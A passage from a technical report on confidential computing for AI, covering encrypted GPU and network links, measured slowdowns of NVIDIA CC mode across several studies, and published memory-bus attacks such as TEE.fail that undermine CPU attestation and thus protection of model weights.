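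Expert parallelism across many servers is also a bad fit. Developers of mixture-of-experts models like to spread the experts widely so that each GPU has fewer weights to read. But in the table's example, sending each token's data to its experts moves 32 times as much data as the token adds to the KV cache, not counting the results that have to come back.

A protected 72-GPU rack would solve much of this, since all of these exchanges could stay on encrypted NVLink.

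### Training on thousands of chips

Training is harder to protect because it sends so much data over the network at every step. When many servers each train a copy of a 70-billion-weight model, every GPU sends about 35 GB of gradients per step and receives the same amount. If one CPU core handles both directions, the exchange takes about 7 seconds on the slow path, compared with 0.35 seconds on a direct connection that sends and receives at once.

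The GPUs can overlap some of the exchange with computation, and a developer can use more examples per step to make exchanges less frequent. Sharded training increases traffic by roughly half because the GPUs must also fetch the weights. Asad and Grunseid trained models on one eight-GPU server, so their results don't show how a protected run would perform on thousands of chips.

Servers in a large run must also be able to trust each other. With 8,000 GPUs in 1,000 servers, there are 499,500 pairs of servers, too many for every server to check every other server's attestation report. A central verifier can instead check each server once and issue it a short-lived certificate. Two servers then use their certificates to set up an encrypted connection. Servers fail often at this scale, and each replacement must pass the check before it joins the run.

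### Admitting the network card to the TEE

The most direct remedy is to extend TDISP from the GPU to the network card. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the trusted boundary if the virtual machine admitted both devices.

TDISP and IDE protect the data only as far as the network card. The card would hold plaintext, so it would become part of the trusted computing base and would have to encrypt the data before sending it to another server. The devices and the trusted component on the CPU's side would hold the keys for the PCIe link, but the confidential virtual machine should supply the keys for the network, because otherwise the operator could decrypt the traffic after it left the card.

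Some of the parts exist. NVIDIA offers signed attestation for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, and lists TDISP and IDE among the features of the Vera rack. But in June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support for using TDISP with the GPU and network card together was not yet shipping on their Blackwell system. NVIDIA does not state in its description of the Vera rack that GPUDirect RDMA works in confidential mode.

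### Encryption on network cards and data processing units

NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network cards, which provide 1.6 terabits per second per GPU in the Vera rack, have circuits that speed up two network encryption protocols, IPsec and PSP. NVIDIA says these can secure communication between GPUs. The card encrypts network traffic so the CPU does not have to. This protects data on the cables and switches between servers, but not on the way from the GPU to the card.

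Whether the encryption hides anything from the cloud company depends on who controls the keys. On the Vera rack, a BlueField-4 can control the network cards. The BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that runs the data centre's networking, storage and security software. NVIDIA says that in its BlueField Astra design, the DPU controls all network traffic to and from a compute tray. The cloud company runs the software on the DPU, while the tenant can use the network cards to move data but cannot manage them.

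NVIDIA presents Astra as a way to separate tenants, and its description covers network policies but not encryption keys. If the cloud company also installs the keys through the DPU, the encryption protects tenants from each other and from someone tapping a cable, but doesn't protect the weights from the cloud company.

Astra may also conflict with TDISP, which requires a device to lock its security settings before a TEE accepts it. The cloud company needs to adjust network policies while the card is in use, so NVIDIA would have to separate the settings that only direct traffic from those that could expose plaintext.

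The BlueField-4 DPU can itself encrypt 800 gigabits per second. The four GPUs in a Vera tray can together send 6.4 terabits per second through their network cards, eight times as much. The DPU is therefore better suited to encrypting storage and user traffic than traffic between GPUs.

NVIDIA has designed a system that stores KV caches on flash drives outside the rack and uses BlueField-4 DPUs to manage the transfers. A KV cache can reveal the prompt it came from, so a confidential service should encrypt the cache inside the TEE before sending it to storage, using a key that the DPUs never receive.

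Vera Rubin systems have hardware for network encryption. Until a cloud company offers it with keys that only the tenant's TEE controls, a developer who distrusts the operator has to encrypt the traffic in software. This works today and keeps the keys inside the confidential virtual machines, but the traffic takes the slow path.

### Support by scale

| Scale | Hardware | Links encrypted | Status in December 2026 | Date |
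|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | H100 | CPU to GPU | Generally available | First half of 2024 |
| One GPU | B200 | CPU to GPU | Generally available | August 2025 |
| One server | Eight H100s or H200s | CPU to GPU only | Generally available | April 2025 |
| One server | Eight B200s | CPU to GPU, and NVLink | Available | Deployment guide by April 2026, containers in May 2026 |
| One server | Eight B300s | CPU to GPU, and NVLink | Supported | 2026 |
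| One server | Eight Rubin GPUs with x86 CPUs | Probably the same as B200 | Support announced | October 2026 |
| One rack | Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not established for all 72 GPUs | Support announced, size of boundary unconfirmed | October 2026 |
| One rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CPU to GPU, CPU to CPU, NVLink and PCIe, according to NVIDIA | Rack available, protected use of all 72 GPUs unconfirmed | Announced January 2026, in a public cloud by October 2026 |
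| Many servers or racks | Blackwell servers | Network traffic, if the tenant's software encrypts it | Possible through the CPUs, with direct RDMA blocked | As of June 2026 |
| Many servers or racks | Vera Rubin racks | Network traffic, using ConnectX-9 | Hardware available, tenant control of keys and direct RDMA unconfirmed | Announced January 2026 |

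## What the protection costs in speed

On a Blackwell server with well-configured software, CC mode reduces inference speed by a few per cent. With software that hasn't been adapted to CC mode, the same hardware can lose a third or more of its throughput. Published tests of training show losses of 10% to 32%.

Asad and Grunseid ran the most carefully controlled study, in June 2026. They did each test once with the protection on and once with it off, on one server with eight B200s, using the same GPUs, disks and copy of the model. The protected runs also used TDX, so the results include any slowdown from encrypting the CPU's memory.

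| Workload | GPUs | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 8 | About 3% less throughput |
| The same model | 4 | 1.5% less throughput |
| Answering requests, Qwen3-8B, software as shipped | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Answering requests, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Under 1% less throughput in the main test |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model in bf16 (16-bit numbers) | 8 | 13% more time |
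| Training the same model in FP8 (8-bit numbers) | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% more time |

Studies of CC mode use two different measures of slowdown, lost throughput and added time. If a step takes r times as long, throughput falls by a fraction 1 − 1/r. A step that takes 50% longer reduces throughput by a third, and one that takes twice as long halves it. To restore the original throughput, an operator needs r times as many GPUs.

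### A model of the cost

CC mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed a job of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300. It took 7,029 milliseconds with the protection off and 7,038 with it on. A separate test found that GPU memory was 9% slower with the protection on, which is odd if the firewall alone protects the memory, but Yin and Wang did not investigate further.

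Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to two other things: the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, and the traffic between GPUs. Their account amounts to this estimate for one step of the model's work:

extra time ≈ N × c + s × L

Here N is the number of commands the CPU sends during the step, c is the extra time per command, L is the time the GPUs spend waiting for data from each other, and s is the fraction by which CC mode lengthens that wait. The first term does not depend on how many requests the server handles at once, while the second grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange.

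### The cost of each command

Most commands tell the GPU to start a kernel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that timed these commands without any serving software. Each took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds.

They then ran a model with 9 billion weights on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with eight requests at a time. By their count, vLLM sends about 185 commands in each step, and each step generates one new token for every request. At 12 microseconds each, 185 commands should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which cut throughput by a third.

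Software can avoid most of this slowdown with CUDA graphs. The CPU records a sequence of kernels once, then replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step. CC mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent every command separately, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph contained the entire step. vLLM already uses CUDA graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer, so the CPU still has to send many commands.

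The added 12 microseconds per command is a minimum. In the imitation model, 181 commands should have added 2.2 milliseconds at that rate, but they added 3.7. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, the added time rose to about 31 microseconds per command, so 185 commands would add 5.7 milliseconds to every step.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar jump on B300s. Starting a kernel took 7.4 microseconds with the protection off and 26 with it on, and the overhead doubled when they went from one GPU to several. H200s showed no such jump. Verma and Drean could not explain the jump but observed that most of the time went into setting up the encryption and little into the encryption itself.

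The fixed overhead slows a busy server proportionally less, because each step does more work for the same number of commands. Asad and Grunseid expect the 50% increase they measured on vLLM to fall towards 15% at the load of a commercial service. Verma and Drean saw the same trend with Kimi K2.6, a large mixture-of-experts model, on eight B300s, where the delay between tokens rose by 118% with one short request and by 49% with 32 long ones.

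### Copies that hold up the next step

At the end of each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Serving software normally requests this copy without waiting for it to finish, so the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU is still finishing the current one. In CC mode, the data has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the request doesn't return until the copy is complete. The scheduler, which plans the next step, has to wait for the copy, and then the GPU has to wait for the scheduler.

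The copy is tiny, but losing the overlap slows generation substantially. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another serving program, with 64 requests at a time, the GPU was busy 74% of the time without protection and 57% with it. The time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. As a check, they tested a model whose design rules out this overlap with or without protection. Protection slowed that model by only 1.7–2.8%.

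Giving the copy to a separate worker thread fixes this, because that thread can wait without stopping the scheduler. NVIDIA has written patches that do this for SGLang. In one of Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests, the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection.

The "under 1%" result comes from a patched test on a model with 72 billion weights, while the 34–39% it is compared with comes from an unpatched test on a model with 8 billion. With or without the patch, fixed overheads slow larger models proportionally less. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured an 8% loss for a model with 8 billion weights and 1% for one with 70 billion. The time per token is better evidence for the patch's effect. Even with the patch, tests on prompts and answers of various lengths showed a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%.

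Yin and Wang studied the same problem in vLLM, using a 27-billion-weight model on one B300 with 128 requests at a time:

| Setting | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps (vLLM's default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Overlapping makes the unprotected server faster but the protected one slower, so Yin and Wang recommend a one-line setting that turns it off in CC mode. They put the slowdown from protection at about 1% when both servers work one step at a time. Compared with an unprotected server that uses overlapping, the protected server's throughput is 9% lower, at 4,104 tokens per second instead of 4,522.

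They also moved the copy to a worker thread. With 512 requests at a time, this raised the protected server's speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 for the unprotected server. They describe this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but these figures show a recovery of about half. The 92% may come from the patched server's speed, which was 92% of the unprotected server's. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the run.

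The two teams disagree about why vLLM slows down. Yin and Wang rule out the time taken to start kernels and blame small copies from the CPU to the GPU. Each step included six of these copies, and each copy took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03, which accounts for nearly all the lost time. Combining some of the copies or reusing their memory hardly helped, but turning off the overlap did help, so the copies probably spent most of their time waiting for other transfers.

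Asad and Grunseid give two explanations for the same vLLM result. They attribute the whole loss to the 185 commands in one place, but elsewhere they list the result as an example of the missing worker thread. Both teams may be right about their own tests. With eight requests, the GPU finishes its work quickly and has to wait for commands. With 128 requests, the GPU has enough work that the CPU can send commands ahead of time, so the blocked copies matter more.

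CC mode does not make the GPU draw more power, and Asad and Grunseid conclude that it does not affect energy use. Their conclusion holds for their well-configured runs. In the unpatched test of Qwen3-8B, however, power fell from 687 to 543 watts but throughput fell by a larger percentage, so each token took about 29% more energy.

### The cost of encrypted NVLink

A model on several GPUs also pays for its traffic over NVLink. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* promised that performance "will not degrade" on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid did find a loss when they tested four B200s:

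| Transfer between GPUs | CC off | CC on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies by the copy engines | 9,170–18,471 GB/s | 8,070–16,411 GB/s | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Copies by the compute engines | 8,591–9,388 GB/s | 7,017–7,693 GB/s | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
| Small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About four times the delay |

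Asad and Grunseid report that the all-reduce and the all-to-all exchange each lose 10% of their speed, but their own measurements imply losses of 16% and 13%. A 16% loss makes an all-reduce take about 19% longer. If the GPUs spend 15% of each step waiting for all-reduces, the whole step takes about 3% longer.

Encryption is probably not the main cause of the delay on small messages. Verma and Drean found that each exchange of up to 1 MB took an extra 10–15 microseconds on B300s and 9–13 on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect. If they are right, an operator would gain little by leaving the links unencrypted.

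The delay could add 1.6–2.4 milliseconds per token for a model with 160 all-reduces per token, such as Llama-3-70B. But MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable slowdown on eight B200s with either one request or eight, so its added delay must have been smaller. Asad and Grunseid's software used its own all-reduce routine and recorded it in CUDA graphs, which may have avoided most of the set-up work.

None of the studies separately measured how much speed Blackwell loses because CC mode blocks multicast.

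### How prompts, answers and parallelism change the total

Processing a prompt requires large all-reduces, which make full use of the links' bandwidth. Writing the answer requires much smaller ones, and the GPUs spend most of that time reading the weights from their own memory. A long answer therefore spreads the cost of the prompt over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured this with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, using prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 requests at a time:

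| Length of answer | CC off | CC on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% |

These figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points. The last combination gave a loss of 4.8% in another single run. Asad and Grunseid then ran it five times in each mode, in two sessions, and got losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. Their overall figure of about 3% comes from these repeated runs.

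A service that gives short answers to long prompts, such as one that sorts documents into categories, will probably lose more than 10% of its speed. An assistant that writes long reports or programs should lose much less.

Tensor parallelism over fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7 over four GPUs instead of eight, the loss fell to 1.5%, and the four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight had. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of the model and serve nearly twice as many tokens as with one copy split over all eight. Verma and Drean found the same pattern with Kimi K2.6 on vLLM, where a single request ran at 59% of normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. This works only if the model fits on fewer GPUs, so the largest models benefit least.

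Expert and data parallelism avoid the all-reduces after attention. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-weight Qwen model this way, with answers of 256 tokens. The loss of speed fell from 11.1% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 1.9% for prompts of 32,000. With tensor parallelism, MiniMax-M2.7's loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs. Protection also doesn't always slow long prompts under tensor parallelism. MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 2,048.

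Speculative decoding normally speeds up a service by having the software guess several tokens ahead and the model check them together, but it also requires more exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of CC mode on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%, so operators should test whether it is still worthwhile in that mode.

### Loading the weights

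Before a model can answer anything, its weights have to cross from the CPU to the GPUs. If a model takes up 1 TB and the operator spreads it over eight GPUs, each GPU receives 125 GB. The time depends on how fast the encrypted link is, and the studies disagree about that:

| Speed to each GPU | Conditions | Time for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GB/s | CC on, Asad and Grunseid's slower test | 36 s |
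| 10 GB/s | CC on, Asad and Grunseid's faster test | 12.5 s |
| 15 GB/s | CC on, Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | 8.3 s |
| 34 GB/s | CC on, Yin and Wang, several processes | 3.7 s |
| 51.6 GB/s | CC off | 2.4 s |

Part of the range comes from the kind of CPU memory the software uses. Programmers usually choose pinned memory because the GPU can read it directly, but CC mode prevents this. Verma and Drean found that transfers from pinned memory fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s in CC mode, while transfers from ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15 GB/s, so ordinary memory is the faster choice in CC mode.

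Transfer speed also depends on the number of CUDA contexts, the working environments that CUDA sets up for programs on the GPU. All transfers within one context share the same encrypted channel, which would explain why extra threads didn't help Asad and Grunseid. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s by running several processes, each with its own context. They used one GPU, so it is uncertain whether a server could reach that speed on eight at once.

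Even the slowest figure in the table matters little for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks. Reading from storage may be slower anyway, since 1 TB at 10 GB/s takes 100 seconds. Loading time matters more to an operator who switches between models or adds servers when demand rises.

The software that loads a model can waste far more time than the link does. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, onto one protected B300. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, although the link could have carried the data in about 6. Eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds, and a faster loader cut it to 36. Loading took 8.4 seconds with a set of contexts that their software prepared in advance. Yin and Wang describe the 34-fold difference between the slowest and fastest runs as a slowdown from CC mode, but both runs had CC mode on. They did not report how long the default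 loader takes with it off.

The slow link also affects services that move parts of the KV cache to CPU memory to make room on the GPU. In Yin and Wang's test, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds when 1.1 GiB of cache had to be brought back for each request. Turning off vLLM's overlapping steps reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds. Moving less of the cache also helped. On an RTX Pro 6000, they set vLLM to save only blocks that had already appeared twice, and the wait fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

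### Training

Asad and Grunseid attribute all the added time in their training tests to encrypted traffic over NVLink. A step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 in bf16, and 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 for the mixture-of-experts model.

In FP8, a step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5. Asad and Grunseid explain that FP8 speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the step. They recommend bf16 for protected training on eight GPUs. Their explanation is sensible, but FP8 was slower than bf16 in this test even without protection. The set-up may therefore have had other problems, and the results do not show how a well-tuned FP8 run would perform.

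Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs:

| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | All weights | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | All weights | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | LoRA | 29.7% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This reduces the arithmetic, but the CPU still sends many of the same commands, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step's time.

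Asad and Grunseid's three results convert to throughput losses of 12%, 19% and 10%. The remaining difference between the studies may come from software. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, which NVIDIA designed for training large models efficiently, while Verma and Drean used NVIDIA's AutoModel with a general-purpose model library. NVLink encryption can't have caused the losses on H200s, which send NVLink traffic in plaintext. Verma and Drean did not break down their training results by cause, so it is uncertain how much commands, copies and exchanges each contributed.

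### Why the published figures disagree

In 2026, NVIDIA published a test of a B300 server running the same 397-billion-weight Qwen model that Asad and Grunseid used, with patched SGLang and between 4 and 256 requests at a time. It reported throughput losses of 2.0–7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 1.0–3.5% or slightly more for prompts of 8,192, with an average of 3.9% over all 14 combinations. NVIDIA claimed "98% of performance" in the headline, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. Its wording in the text, "up to 98%", is closer to the data.

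The test may understate how much the protection slows the server, for two reasons. NVIDIA says the table covers the time to the first token, but gives no figures for it. The unprotected server also ran without symmetric memory, which NVIDIA has elsewhere credited with up to 2.5 times the performance for small and medium messages on eight-GPU systems. On its product page, NVIDIA now more cautiously promises "near-native performance" that depends on the workload, platform and configuration.

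The older H100 is also slower in CC mode. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one rented GPU in Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to normal. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected server's throughput. They did not measure where the time went or name the serving software, so their results don't show how much of the loss a patch would recover.

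The delay figures need more caution. In the main test, 10 requests arrived per second for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. In a separate test, the unprotected GPU completed at most about 1.5 requests per second with the smaller model and 1.0 with the larger one. If requests were of similar length in both tests, a long queue must have built up in the main test, and the reported increases of 22% and 28% in the wait for the first token mostly reflect that queue.

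| Study | GPUs | Software for answering requests | Throughput lost when answering requests | The authors' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1–8 B200s | SGLang and vLLM | About 0–15% with patches, 33–39% on one GPU without | Confidential AI sells confidential computing products |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% | Sells the chips |
| Verma and Drean | B300s and H200s | vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM | About 1% at best with adapted software, up to 57% without | Tinfoil sells access to models that run in TEEs |
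| Yin and Wang | Mainly one B300 | vLLM | 1–28% in the main tests, up to 59% in one that relied on speculative decoding | Phala sells a confidential AI platform |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not named | 10–18% | Anonym, part of Mozilla, processes sensitive advertising data |

Software explains most of the disagreement. Verma and Drean tested the same 31-billion-weight model on one B300 with three serving programs. The time between tokens rose by about 30% with vLLM, and by as little as 1% with a program that NVIDIA had adapted to CC mode. Load explains much of the rest. Yin and Wang's lowest loss, 1.1%, came from a test in which requests arrived slowly enough to leave the server idle much of the time. Measurement errors can also matter. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. After they restarted the machine, the loss was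 2%.

The authors' commercial interests mostly favour low figures. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) uses Yin and Wang's results to promote the company's platform. But Confidential AI, Tinfoil and Phala can also benefit from showing that default software performs badly, because customers may then pay for their expertise. Anonym is more like a customer for the hardware, and Wang and colleagues give the most cautious advice, which is to reserve 15–25% extra capacity at first. For a patched Blackwell server, 5–10% is a more reasonable starting point, unless the service gives short answers.

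Older figures cover an even wider range. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post, contrasts a 2024 study of Hopper GPUs, which found less than 7% overhead for most requests, with a 2025 study of distributed training, in which jobs took up to 41 times as long as normal. Verma and Drean knew of only one earlier paper on multiple Hopper GPUs, and it used emulated drivers, so its results are a poor guide to the hardware and software available now.

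Faster chips could lose a larger share of their speed, because the same delays take up more of each step as the GPU's own work gets faster. Yin and Wang found that the encrypted link carried 10–12 GB/s on an H200, an RTX Pro 6000 and a B300. A similar vLLM workload lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300, although the two chips needed different versions of vLLM. The direct encrypted links that NVIDIA advertises for the Vera Rubin rack should remove much of this bottleneck, but none of the five studies tested that rack or any protected group of more than eight GPUs.

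## Attacks, and what the protection leaves exposed

In autumn 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD server CPUs, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. None of the attacks broke an NVIDIA GPU, but a confidential GPU depends on the CPU beside it. One attack let the researchers pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running a workload with no protection.

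### Devices on the memory bus

A server's main memory is on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. In all three attacks, the researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot, so that traffic between the CPU and the memory passed through it.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads this traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team used second-hand electronics to extract the key used to sign attestation reports for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program.

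Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. According to Intel (2025), this gave the team read and write access to memory protected by SGX. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also defeats AMD's SEV-SNP. The hardware cost less than €50. KU Leuven says the attack bypasses the fixes Intel and AMD made after the same group's BadRAM attack in 2024.

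Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to the newer DDR5 in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe using it to steal an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
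| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX, and defeated SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestation, and stole a program's signing key from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

The attacks exploit a shared weakness in how server CPUs encrypt memory. With a key K, the same plaintext P at the same address a always gives the same ciphertext:

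C = E_K(a, P)

An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the ciphertext C but can tell when a value recurs. If a secret determines which of a few known values a program reads, the pattern of repeats can reveal the secret. AES-GCM, which protects the PCIe link to the GPU, avoids this problem by using a new initialization vector for every message. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB. Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to 1 TB on servers.

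This weakness is much more dangerous for keys than for weights. The CPU encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so one block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, which have too many possible combinations for an attacker to list. The full set of weights is also too large to extract through a slow leak. At 1,000 bits per second, extracting a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, while a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

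### What a stolen CPU key does to trust in the GPU

Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen Intel key to sign a valid report for any software on any machine. They tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX virtual machines. They presented an attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running a language-model application outside any TEE.

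The GPU's report was genuine, and the researchers did not need any of NVIDIA's keys. Binding the CPU and GPU reports together is supposed to stop an operator from presenting another GPU's report, but the binding depends on the CPU's signature. Anyone who can forge that signature can attach any GPU report. A draft standard at the IETF, which sets internet standards, combines evidence about the CPU, the virtual machine and the NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It should stop an operator who only forwards reports, but probably not one who holds a stolen Intel key.

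A thief who has copied the encrypted weights from storage may not need to visit the data centre where the model runs. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and send the key broker a forged report. If the broker accepts any up-to-date Intel CPU and doesn't check who is making the request, it would release the key that decrypts the weights. The broker can prevent this by accepting only specific CPUs that the developer knows are in secure buildings.

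Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, but Chuang and colleagues, who developed the attack, claim this only for Intel. On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, they stole a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding, a new AMD feature, did not prevent this because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not cover the memory bus.

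The AMD result is still serious for model weights because the virtual machine's memory also holds the session keys that the driver shares with the GPU and the private key that decrypts the broker's reply. An attacker who obtained either could get the weights without forging a report.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem in current chips. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

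NVIDIA also excludes some physical attacks, but a narrower set. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the IBM and Ohio State study, explains that the design assumes an attacker may tap the PCIe link. The design excludes only advanced attacks, such as opening the GPU package to probe the connections to its memory. The later version adds that anyone who tries this is likely to destroy the chip.

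This position is easier to defend than the CPU makers', because the GPU's memory is sealed in its package. But someone with access to the server can attack the CPU's memory modules instead.

The CPU makers argue that they designed these protections for data centres, where the operator guards the building. On that view, confidential computing protects against hackers and administrators who reach the server through software, and locks and guards protect against anyone who tries to reach it physically.

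Critics reply that many customers use confidential computing because they do not trust the operator. Developers who ship encrypted weights to a customer's own building are in this position. A government may also be able to order a data centre on its territory to cooperate.

Physical attacks on TEEs can be carried out with inexpensive equipment, although defenders of TEEs have often argued that they need a laboratory and expensive tools. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn a program's memory access patterns by watching the addresses, which the CPU did not encrypt. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment in that work. They built their own for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers, which record digital signals.

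The rest of the dispute is mostly about what the technology promises. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates confidential execution, proof of which software is running, and proof of who has physical custody of the machine. Intel and AMD provide the first two and tell customers in their technical documents to arrange the third. Claims that a customer need not trust the cloud provider omit this third requirement. Cohere, for example, does not count the cloud provider among the parties its users must trust. After TEE.fail, that is reasonable for the provider's software and remote administrators, but not for staff who can open the servers.

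### Guarding the machine and proving where it is

Physical security can stop a lone insider from using TEE.fail if the operator ensures that nobody who enters the server halls also has an administrator's account, because the attack requires both access to the memory modules and control of the host's operating system. Guards and cameras also help, but the guards may have little time to react. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack". That can only refer to the final steps, since the researchers first had to build the attack device and study how the server uses its memory.

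Tamper detection could help where guards are absent or work for the attacker. For instance, a server could erase its keys when someone opens the case. But the attestation reports that key brokers check today describe firmware, software and settings, so a broker cannot tell from them whether anyone has opened the server. Checking the memory at start-up is not enough, because Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on. A useful sensor would have to work continuously and send the developer a signal that the operator could not fake.

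Proof of location has advanced the most. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote verifier normally cannot independently check where a machine is, or whether someone is relaying its reports from another machine. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, operators of TEE services began adopting location checks, and that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved CPUs.

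Some cloud companies already provide part of the evidence. Rezabek (2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure checks TEE evidence and issues its own tokens, while Google signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its virtual machines. A developer can use these certificates to confirm that a machine is in Google's cloud.

Such proof requires trusting the cloud company again. Rezabek's design explicitly relies on the provider to keep the hardware intact and issue honest certificates, though not to keep the data secret. That works well against an impostor who claims to run a secure data centre, but not against a real cloud company that is hostile or acting under a government's orders, which would sign the certificate and then open the server.

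### Attacks that need only software

The vendors' threat model covers an attacker who has taken over the host but cannot enter the building. Gu and colleagues list eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. They warn that compromising the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine handles the data first and fully controls the GPU's settings.

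Many of these attacks exploit the host's remaining powers over the virtual machine, such as interrupting it at chosen moments or measuring how it uses shared parts of the processor. In 2026, an attack called TELESCOPE extracted data from TDX by reading a neighbouring core's performance counters, which record events inside the processor. CacheWarp, disclosed in 2023, was the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's protection against changes to data, according to Unmitigated Risk.

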